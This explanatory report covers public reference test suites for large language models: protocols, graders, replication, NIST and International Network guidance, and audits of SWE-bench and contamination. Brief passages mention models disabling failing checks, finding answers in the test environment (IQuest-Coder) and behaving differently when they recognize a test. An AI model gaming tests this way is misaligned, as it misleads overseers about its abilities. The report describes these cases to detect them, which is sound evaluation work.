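# Public Reference Test Suites for Large Language Models

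## What a reference test suite is and what it means for two tests to match

A public reference test suite for large language models is a published set of questions and tasks, together with a fixed procedure for running them, rules for scoring the answers, and results from models already tested. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. CSET, a technology policy group at Georgetown University, explains that these models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and that researchers cannot easily tell from this training which tasks a model will be able to do. Companies therefore test models before releasing them, customers test them before buying them, and governments test them to find out whether they could help someone attack a computer network. A shared suite lets all these groups compare results, much as chemistry laboratories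 check their instruments on a sample whose composition they already know.

The comparison is harder than it sounds, because a score depends on many choices besides the choice of model.

### From a question to a published score

An *item* is a single test question or task. One example comes from the documentation for Inspect, free software for testing models published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. In a short story, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, and a pair of boots is in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning, and the expected answer is "bathtub".

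Before the item can yield a score, the tester has to settle many details, such as whether the model sees the story alone or with an instruction to answer in one word, whether it may reason at length first, and how many attempts it gets. The *protocol* is the full set of these decisions. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes in it the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring of its output. The *harness* is the software that carries out the protocol by sending each item to the model, collecting the answers and scoring them. In UK AISI's Inspect, a tester builds a test from three components: a dataset of items, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model, and a "scorer" that evaluates the answer.

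Suppose the model replies, "In the bathtub, before Chloe moved them." A person would mark that correct. A program that requires an exact match with the stored word would mark it wrong, while one that only searches for "bathtub" would also accept "anywhere except the bathtub". The rule, program, person or model that decides whether a reply is correct is called the *grader*. UK AISI's example uses a language model, which can handle answers phrased in different ways. But the best tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, so the grader shares some of the weaknesses of the model it tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that model graders vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders.

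Many current tests require a model to complete a task, such as booking a flight or repairing a program, that takes tools and several steps. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that makes this possible. A test of such an agent measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic notes, so two laboratories that put the same model in different scaffolds have tested two different systems. An agent may also say it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so the grader has to check the airline's database for the reservation. Even then, the grading criteria can be wrong. In τ2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the item as written, though its solution was better for the customer.

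*Elicitation* is the work testers put into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. Testers who do too little of it miss abilities that the model doesn't show under default settings. The Network also warns of the opposite error, overfitting, in which testers tune the set-up so closely to particular items that the score no longer carries over to others. Two honest testers can get very different scores because one spent a month on elicitation and the other spent an afternoon.

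Answers vary between attempts, so testers usually run each item several times, and the score depends on how they combine the attempts. For a model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt and three attempts per item, the expected average is 75%. If one success is enough to count an item as solved, the expected score rises to 98%. If all three attempts must succeed, it falls to 42%. A launch announcement could report any of these numbers as the model's result.

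### Benchmarks, reference test suites and testbeds

A *benchmark* is a set of items and a metric, such as the percentage of correct answers. A well-known example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Two laboratories can both report a "GSM8K score" even if they used different prompts and graders. Sharing code reduces these differences. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* packages the benchmark so that anyone can install it and run it with the same software.

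A *reference test suite* adds a fixed protocol, reference software and reference results to a benchmark. The reference results let a laboratory new to the suite check its set-up by first testing a model that others have already tested. If it gets 70% where the reference result is 85%, it looks for the fault in its own set-up before testing anything new. A bare benchmark offers no such check, so the laboratory could mistake a broken harness for a weak model.

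A *testbed* is the environment in which tests run, including the computers, data, software and rules about who may see what. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, began operating one in 2026. Its AITE program, which PYMNTS described in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, runs models on blind test data to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the test questions. One testbed can host many suites, including public suites, which can run in any number of testbeds.

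People in the field use these terms more loosely. The Network says "evaluation" where many people say "benchmark", and Anthropic uses "evaluation suite" for any collection of tasks designed to measure particular capabilities or behaviors, with or without reference results.

### Who runs the tests

The *developer*, the company or group that trained the model, knows it best. Its staff can test unfinished versions, switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, use the company's own computers and keep testing for months. The developer also has an interest in the outcome. According to CSET, benchmark results are usually the headline numbers at a model's launch, which encourages "benchmark chasing", training a model specifically to do well on a given test.

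*Third-party evaluators* include universities, commercial auditors and nonprofits such as METR, which studies what models can do autonomously, but not developers or government bodies. Most access a model as a paying customer does, over the internet and with the safeguards on, and the Network expects that they will often be short of resources. It advises them to check early results against the developer's published scores, because the company hosting a model may be serving a degraded copy of it. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the score comes close to the developer's can no longer present the similar score as independent confirmation.

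Government *institutes* have no product to sell and can call on state specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. Their access to unreleased models depends largely on voluntary agreements. The US institute has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The time an institute has for testing before a release usually depends on the developer's schedule.

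UK AISI was formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, housed at NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and assigned it to evaluate both American and foreign systems, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. NIST dates the change to June 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The legal definition stayed the same, as Stanciuc noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

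By November NIST was calling the center CAISSI in its publications, and the center's page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The "SI" in NIST titles such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) therefore refers to what others call AI. Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The center is independent of developers, but it is not neutral between countries, because its mandate includes securing American dominance of international standards.

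The International Network that published *Best Practice* started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of them have tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarizes one joint exercise that tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

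### Three degrees of replication

A second laboratory can repeat a test with more or less independence from the one that ran it first.

The least independent repeat test uses the same items and the same code, but results can still differ. Testers can set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, but the Network points out that some variation remains, for instance because of how hosting companies batch requests. The same model can also have materially different abilities when hosted by different companies, for example if one stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* is how closely they agree between laboratories. Good agreement at this level rules out flukes and clerical slips, but it cannot reveal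 a mistake in the code, since both laboratories have the same mistake.

A laboratory that takes the same items and writes its own code learns more, because it has to work from the written protocol. Omissions from the protocol then tend to show up as a difference in scores. Anthropic describes such an omission in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. A task could require a script without specifying where to save it, although the grader checked only one location. If a second laboratory wrote a grader that checked more locations, that grader would pass agents that the original failed.

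The second laboratory can instead write different items meant to measure the same ability, such as finding security flaws in software. Agreement is then most informative, because it can't easily be explained by a shared bug or by a model having memorized the questions. In its statistical guidance, AI 800-3, NIST makes a related distinction between performance on one fixed benchmark and performance on the wider population of similar questions. Disagreement is much harder to interpret, because one set may be more difficult, or the two sets may measure different abilities under the same name. Comparing raw percentages means little unless someone has put the difficulty of both sets on a common scale.

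An *in-house replication* is a developer's own run of a test that an institute or third-party evaluator has run or designed. It can be done at any of these levels.

### Matching on a score, a ranking or a decision

Two results *match* if they agree within a tolerance that the parties fixed before seeing the results. Without that tolerance, anyone could call any two numbers close. Choosing its width is a statistical question that depends partly on the number of items and attempts.

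Two tests can match in the scores they give, in how they rank several models, or in the decisions people make from the results. If one test has a stricter grader that takes ten points off every model, the scores differ but the ranking stays the same. Rankings can also differ when scores are close. Two laboratories whose scores agree to within three points on every model can still disagree about which of two models is better if those models are only a point apart.

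Two test results can also be compared by the decisions they lead to, because some developers have tied their conduct to test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that commit them to certain actions if a model scores high on tests of dangerous abilities, as CSET describes. For example, a company might promise extra security for any model that can complete at least half of 200 simulated break-ins. Its own staff might measure 71% using an elaborate scaffold, while an institute with a plainer scaffold measures 58%. Few people would accept a tolerance of 13 points, so the scores do not match, but both are above the 50% threshold and the company has to add the security either way.

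When the company's next model is tested, its staff count 98 successes and the institute counts 102, or 49% against 51%. Either laboratory could get a gap that large by chance if it ran its own test twice. Yet the extra security is required under the institute's figure and not under the company's.

Agreement on the first model was also weak evidence of the tests' quality, because the model was so far above the threshold that even a rather poor test would have led to the same decision. A company and an institute could agree on every decision for years and learn little about the quality of their measurements if none of the models they tested came near a threshold.

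## Official guidance on what a shared test must specify

In 2026 two official bodies published guides to automated testing of language models, in which software grades the answers. NIST released a draft of its guide, AI 800-2, on January 30 and invited comments until March 31 in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its own guide in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network was still citing NIST's January draft then, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. On November 24 NIST published a draft on another kind of test, which measures "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person can do. Comments on that draft are open until February 22.

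Both guides record what experienced testers agree on, which is good evidence about which details matter. The Network reports no trial in which several laboratories followed the same guide and compared their scores, which would show whether following the advice produces matching results. The guides are also not fully independent of each other. The Network built on 800-2, and NIST hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where Network members reached a "preliminary consensus" that, according to NIST, reflects much of its center's work.

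The Network writes for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. NIST also names developers, and companies that deploy models, as its audience. Its practices are voluntary.

### Deciding what to measure

The Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark. Comparing several models requires different test items than assessing whether a single model could help with cyberattacks. The purpose also affects scoring. A company testing a model that screens job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out unqualified ones, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other. Testers who skip this step tend to run whatever benchmark is convenient and decide afterwards what the results show.

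The next step is to define the *construct*, the ability the test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The Network wants a definition precise enough to apply, a list of what it excludes, and separate measurement of any component skills. If a chemistry question comes with a long table of data, a model may fail because it misreads the table, and the score won't show whether it lacked that skill or the chemistry. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, which the Network cites, makes eight recommendations on this subject, starting with defining the phenomenon and measuring only that. Replication doesn't guard against a badly chosen construct, because two laboratories can get the same score on a test that measures the wrong thing.

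Then come the items. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST wants evaluators to document whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or only serves as a proxy. The Network advises them to read test items by hand and to check several properties:

- **Difficulty.** Items that every model gets right, or that none does, can't separate the models. A human baseline helps too, because without one nobody knows whether 10% is a good score.
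- **Variety and number.** If all the items share some quirk of wording, the score partly measures how models handle the quirk. With too few items, chance swamps real differences.
- **Contamination.** Training on questions in the same format can raise a score, even if the model never saw the items themselves.

The Network also says testers should justify the decision to automate. Testers who have committed to automatic grading tend to favor abilities that a machine can score easily, and may end up measuring those instead of the one they care about. According to Smith's summary, NIST thinks automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers.

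### Running the test and reporting it

NIST and the Network both want a protocol that allows comparison between models, resembles real use and keeps costs under control. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST adds a fourth aim, performance optimization (its term for elicitation). Smith reports that NIST also singles out internet access as an especially consequential setting, because a model that can search the web may find the answers online.

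The Network recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets to guard against overfitting during elicitation. Testers explore the model's behavior by hand on two to five items, try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, and use the evaluation set once, for the final score. The Network suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation. It ranks tuning on the evaluation items among the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation.

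A shared suite can't adopt this advice unchanged. The Network tells evaluators to make their own split if a benchmark comes without one, but two laboratories that do so will report scores on different items, so the suite's publisher has to fix the split for everyone. The suggested proportions also make scores imprecise for a suite of ordinary size. If 100 of 500 items are used for evaluation, a model that gets half of those 100 right has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The Network says in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a publisher can reasonably keep the tuning set small.

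For code, the Network recommends the ordinary software practices of numbered versions, interchangeable parts and written documentation. Version numbers help prevent the common mistake of comparing scores from before and after a correction to the answer key.

For each run, the Network wants laboratories to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any grading model's work. They should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the code and every setting. Labels should distinguish trial runs from the final one, because otherwise a laboratory could present the best of several runs as the result, perhaps without realizing it. The Network's glossary endorses *preregistration*, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start working with the model.

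Many faults don't show up in average scores, so debugging requires reading transcripts. A model may have searched for the answers online, disabled a check that its program was failing, or found a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It may also have refused to answer, or behaved differently because it recognized a test. The Network notes that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an unsolved problem. If there are too many transcripts for people to read, other models can scan them, as long as people check a sample of the results.

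The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, while NIST organizes a third of its guidance around the topic. NIST advises laboratories to report uncertainty and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. Its companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, discusses uncertainty at length. The Princeton researchers suggest that laboratories consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages. Item-level results are far more useful to a second laboratory than an average because they show whether a five-point difference comes from a few items on one topic or from small losses across the test.

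Tests of agents need further specification. The Network puts these tests outside its scope and refers readers to 800-2 and other sources, though it says many of its practices carry over. Its members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but UK AISI reported after the San Diego meeting that how to do so was still an open question. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, cites audits that found incomplete answer-checkers and exploitable harnesses across widely used agent benchmarks. He names the test environment as one of two main engineering bottlenecks. For example, each attempt has to be isolated from the others, or an agent might find files that an earlier attempt left behind.

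### A fixed protocol or equal elicitation

Making models' results comparable conflicts with optimizing each model's performance. The Network handles this by treating scoring answers separately from generating them. Scoring should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, since otherwise a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in judging. Prompts and settings may differ between models, because a model's poor result with one prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

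Suppose Model A scores 72% and Model B 64% with a standard prompt. Testers then try 20 prompts on each model, using the tuning items, and run each model's best prompt on the evaluation items. Model A rises to 74% and Model B to 79%, so the standard prompt ranked the models in the wrong order for best performance. A company that had promised extra safeguards for any model above 75% would also have missed Model B if it had relied on the standard prompt.

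A fixed protocol helps a second laboratory repeat a test, since the laboratory can copy a prompt and a list of settings exactly, but not "a serious effort to get the best out of the model". A fixed protocol is also cheap, which matters to evaluators with small budgets, and it removes the advantage of a developer who has spent months learning what its own model responds to. However, the standard prompt may suit the models available when it was written, and their close relatives, because its writer probably tried it on those models.

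Equal elicitation is easier to justify when a test is meant to measure what a model could do for a determined user. Someone planning a cyberattack will keep rewording a request until it works, and so will an ordinary customer with a big enough project. But "equal" is hard to define. It could mean twenty prompts for each model or the same spending on each, although the same money buys many more attempts on a cheap model than on an expensive one. Testers who know one model family well will also write better prompts for it. In practice, test designers can equalize budgets and hope that differences in skill even out.

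A suite can publish both the fixed score and the elicited score, along with the budget used for elicitation. Two laboratories can compare fixed scores to check whether their set-ups agree. The elicited score is a better guide for safety decisions, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on prompting. Other laboratories can't reproduce the elicited score exactly, but they can audit it if the testers record each change, the reason for it and its effect, as the Network recommends. The drawback of publishing both is that developers will tend to quote the higher score in launch announcements.

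The rule of identical scoring can be hard to maintain over time. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization, describes testing how language models recommend houses to buyers. One significant problem it identified was that the company behind the grading model might withdraw the model, which would break the whole test. A suite that relies on another company's model for grading needs a plan for replacing it.

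### A specification sheet for a 500-item suite

NIST has observed that reports of model performance often omit details readers need to judge their validity. The sheet below, for an invented suite called NetFault-500, lists what a second laboratory would need to repeat a run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.2.0, with a digital fingerprint of the item file |
| Purpose | Comparing general-purpose models; unsuitable as the sole basis for a release decision |
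| Construct | Finding the cause of a computer-network fault from logs and settings files; excludes repairing it |
| Items | 300 multiple-choice and 200 short-answer questions in English, 100 on each of five topics |
| Split | 5 exploratory, 145 tuning and 350 evaluation items, listed by number |
| Model under test | Exact version, hosting company, dates of the run, numerical precision if known, safeguards on |
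| Prompt | Full text of all instructions, order of the answer options, no worked examples |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0.7; other sampling settings listed; reasoning effort "medium" or the nearest equivalent, recorded; at most 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply, including reasoning |
| Tools | None; no internet access |
| Attempts | Four per item, each in a fresh conversation |
| Grader, multiple choice | Program that reads the letter on the last line; code supplied |
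| Grader, short answer | Named version of a grading model, with its prompt, settings and rubric |
| Check on the grader | Two people grade 100 sample answers; the grading model must agree with their joint verdict on at least 95 |
| Replacement grader | Passes the same check, then regrades all stored answers to the reference runs |
| Refusals and failures | Refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong, with a separate count of each; the laboratory retries connection errors up to three times and repeats the run if more than 1% remain |
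| Overall score | Average of the four attempts on each item, then the average over the 350 evaluation items |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval, with the formula and code |
| Elicited score | Up to 20 prompts and $500 of computing per model on the tuning items; one final run on the evaluation items |
| Software | Harness version, code fingerprint, list of all installed packages; hardware if the laboratory hosts the model itself |
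| Logs | Every prompt, reply and grading decision, labeled as trial or final |
| Reference results | Item-level results for two downloadable models, which score 62.7% and 81.4% |
| Tolerance | Four points on each reference model |
| Corrections | Faulty items leave the suite only in a new numbered version |

Suppose a second laboratory overlooks the specified token limit, runs the weaker reference model and gets 56.1%. The gap of 6.6 points is outside the tolerance. Both laboratories used the same items, and across 1,400 replies the randomness of the answers alone would rarely separate their scores by more than four points, so something is probably wrong. In the logs, 126 replies break off mid-reasoning because the laboratory's software stops at 4,000 tokens by default. With the limit corrected, the model scores 62.3%, and the laboratory can go on to models that nobody has tested yet.

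Without the reference model, the laboratory would have published scores that were too low, especially for models that reason at length.

An agent suite would also need rows for the scaffold, each tool's version, the environment's starting state, the limits on steps and spending, and the conditions that end an attempt.

### Specifications that a machine can read

People misread specification sheets and leave fields blank. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the specification as a structured file that software can check and act on. The format extends Croissant, a standard for describing datasets. A file lists a task's inputs and outputs, the model or code that performs it, the computing environment, and the metrics with their values. Large benchmarks can be divided into subtasks.

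The team separates the *problem* from the *solution*. A benchmark's publisher writes a problem file that specifies some parts of the test and marks gaps for the rest. Each laboratory then submits a solution file that refers to the problem and fills in the gaps. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The problem file supplies the questions, requires each answer to be a single letter from A to D, and names accuracy as the metric. The solution file adds a model and its results, including an accuracy of 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Software can then check whether the solution meets every requirement. It would reject "The answer is B" because that isn't a single letter, so laboratories couldn't disagree over whether to accept it.

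The larger goal is for AI agents to repeat published tests. An agent would read the file and write its own code for the test from scratch, so it would be unlikely to copy bugs in the original. Benjelloun and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 14% of repeated scores matched the originals exactly. The mismatches often arose because the test conditions were underspecified.

They tried the method on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One agent wrote the task files from the papers, and an agent then wrote working code from the files. They report that the agents produced accurate reproductions, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility. The sample is small, and the conference had selected all five papers for special presentation, so they may be better documented than most. The format also can't supply details that nobody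 recorded. If the original team didn't keep its prompt, the agent has to invent one, and the test then partly measures the agent's guess.

### Objections to the NIST draft

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on 800-2, so the known objections come from groups that released their own comments. NIST does not appear to have published a reply, and without a final version, readers cannot tell which suggestions it accepted.

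The Princeton University researchers argue that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

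For example, two agents could both average 70% on 100 tasks, one by always solving the same 70 and the other by having a 70% chance of solving each task. The first would solve 70 tasks in all five of five runs, while the second would solve only about 17 that consistently. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do the same for the second, which might fail any task. Two laboratories comparing average accuracy would rate the agents as equal.

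The researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate design principle, with repeated runs and deliberate variations in wording and conditions. NIST already lists the number of attempts as a setting, but they think it treats this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They are promoting a framework of their own, and they call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, but their basic argument doesn't depend on that framework. The practical obstacle is expense, since five runs of each item in four wordings would raise NetFault-500 from 1,400 replies per model to 7,000.

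They also found that faulty answer keys distort measures of reliability more than accuracy. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some agents were confident and right but were marked wrong because of the answer key, which made them look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost all scores for how well agents predicted their own failures improved.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups signed the letter from NFHA. They argue that the most consequential decisions are the first ones, about what to measure, and that the draft gives too little guidance on discrimination at that stage. They ask NIST to add two kinds of test for models used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. The first checks whether a model answers otherwise identical requests differently depending on the person's race or other protected characteristic. The second checks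 whether its answers leave one group worse off overall. They also want benchmarks designed for each of these areas, because existing ones were not built to detect patterns such as steering homebuyers towards neighborhoods by race.

This objection is hard to answer from within 800-2, which is mostly about measuring capabilities. A laboratory could follow every practice in it, reproduce a colleague's score exactly, and still learn nothing about steering. But some of the letter's demands go beyond what such a document can do, since the groups ask NIST to "require" certain tests and NIST's practices are voluntary. The groups' experience also supports the Network's advice on checking automatic graders. People auditing the raw data in NFHA's housing test found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

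The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the question of who will use test results. Insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on them, and many of the people involved have no technical training.

### Custom assessments instead of a common suite

For organizations with needs as specific as NFHA's, NIST instead proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the draft framework, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from August 7 to October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method results in a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American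 National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts this approach with relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

One argument for customization is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST applies it to AI benchmarks in the draft and warns that a system optimized for a benchmark may do no better in the real world. Developers are much less likely to train for an assessment that one hospital designed for its own discharge letters than for a famous public suite.

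If two hospitals each design their own assessment, they can't compare their results, and a developer can't run either assessment in advance unless the hospital shares it. Each organization also has to define constructs and validate graders itself, and many will do it badly.

NIST's work on a formal standard is also unlikely to produce a common suite. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST (2025) writes early versions of standards with public comment and then hands them to a private standards organization. Its outline for a standard on AI testing describes an overarching framework, and NIST said the draft would not prescribe methods because the field is changing too fast. NIST also said that after the handover it would have no more influence than a typical contributor. A companion draft on documenting AI models and datasets contains a few requirements, which NIST says bind only those who choose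 to claim conformity with it.

An organization could still include a common suite as one Event in its own TEVV-Athlon. For example, a hospital might run NetFault-500 on the model that manages its computer network, compare the result with others' scores, and test the discharge letters separately.

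## Public questions, hidden questions and sealed testbeds

A complete specification sheet is little help if the items are faulty or the model has already seen the answers. In 2026 OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of AI programming. It recommended a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation.

### Two audits of programming tests

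SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether models can repair real software. Its tasks are problems that someone reported and a programmer fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. Automatic checks, which the model doesn't see, then test whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published a filtered set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

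By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The checks were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks, and in another 18.8% they covered features that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the model must make a diagram tool read type annotations in Python code. The checks require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working repair that uses any other name fails.

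The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model without inside knowledge could therefore hardly score much above 84%. The best models were already at 81%, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its original software project and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public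 tasks are broken. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, but the best model passed 587 (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Some checks accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and this could account for many of the extra passes. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so nobody can correct a published score by adding a fixed number of points.

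The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit, which covered the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### How answers reach a model

Contamination is often accidental. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks are published and discussed in blog posts and code. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its answers are real fixes to popular software that many developers train on. Test items can also enter later rounds of training, for example when a developer trains on stored records of what users typed.

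*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of benchmark contamination. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Those models are now old, but Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination raises scores more in larger models, so the problem doesn't go away as models improve.

Answers can also leak during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a fairly small model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench by looking up the solutions in the test environment, which contained each project's full history, including the later repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings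 after finding that some models had done the same there. A sealed testbed would not prevent this, because the models find the answers in the environment the tester gives them.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new items of equal difficulty and see whether the score falls. Suppose a model gets 82% on the 350 evaluation items of the imaginary suite NetFault-500, and 71% on 350 new ones. With that many items, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. But the new items might be harder, so the testers also run an older model that finished training before the suite was published. If it gets 62% on the old items and 61% on the new ones, difficulty explains about one point of the gap, and the other ten probably come from contamination. Writing the new items costs about as much as writing the first set. The comparison also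 does not detect whether a model has practiced the format without seeing the items, since that practice helps equally on both sets.

Testers can check for contamination with less effort by using the dates of the questions. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop at that date suggests contamination, particularly if models with later training data show the drop later. Without that second comparison, testers can't rule out that the newer problems might just be harder. Testers also have to know when a model's training data ends, and developers may be vague about this or add newer material in later rounds of training.

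Testers can also look for memorized text. Some publishers put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, into their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. A model that recites the string was almost certainly trained on one of the files. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 adjusting its approach based on what worked. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

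GPT-5 had access to the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, and published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. The experiment therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

The faulty tasks are better evidence of a gain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and that the hidden checks would probably test new behavior. Such recall may not explain all 31 successes, but 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole industry had gained in the previous six months.

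A publisher could set this kind of trap on purpose by putting wrong answers to a few items in the answer key. A model that gives those same wrong answers has probably seen the key.

### The dilemma of publishing

OpenAI and an outsider could both audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks, checks and reference repairs were public. The outsider found that some checks required the exact class names used in the original code. If the items had been secret, only their owners could have found the faults, and owners sometimes miss them. Dozens of faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified after three expert reviews of every task.

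Publication also made the answers available to everyone who trains models, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. The company now recommends password protection for test files and strict use of canary strings. Both help prevent accidental training on test data, but they depend on every developer filtering its data, and a developer that wants a higher score can ignore them.

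Test designers have tried several ways to solve this problem. These methods differ mainly in what a developer can repeat on its own computers and whom everyone else has to trust.

### Fully public suites

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a collection of public benchmarks with shared software and a website of results. Along with scores, it publishes detailed records of its runs. The files from Stanford (2025) for one run of a Google model on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 include the requests, the model's answers, statistics for each item and the run's settings. They total about 126 megabytes, of which the settings take up less than two kilobytes. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research organization, has built a similar public collection. For its *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), the institute's engineers tested 11 models on 16 benchmarks and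 released the code and results.

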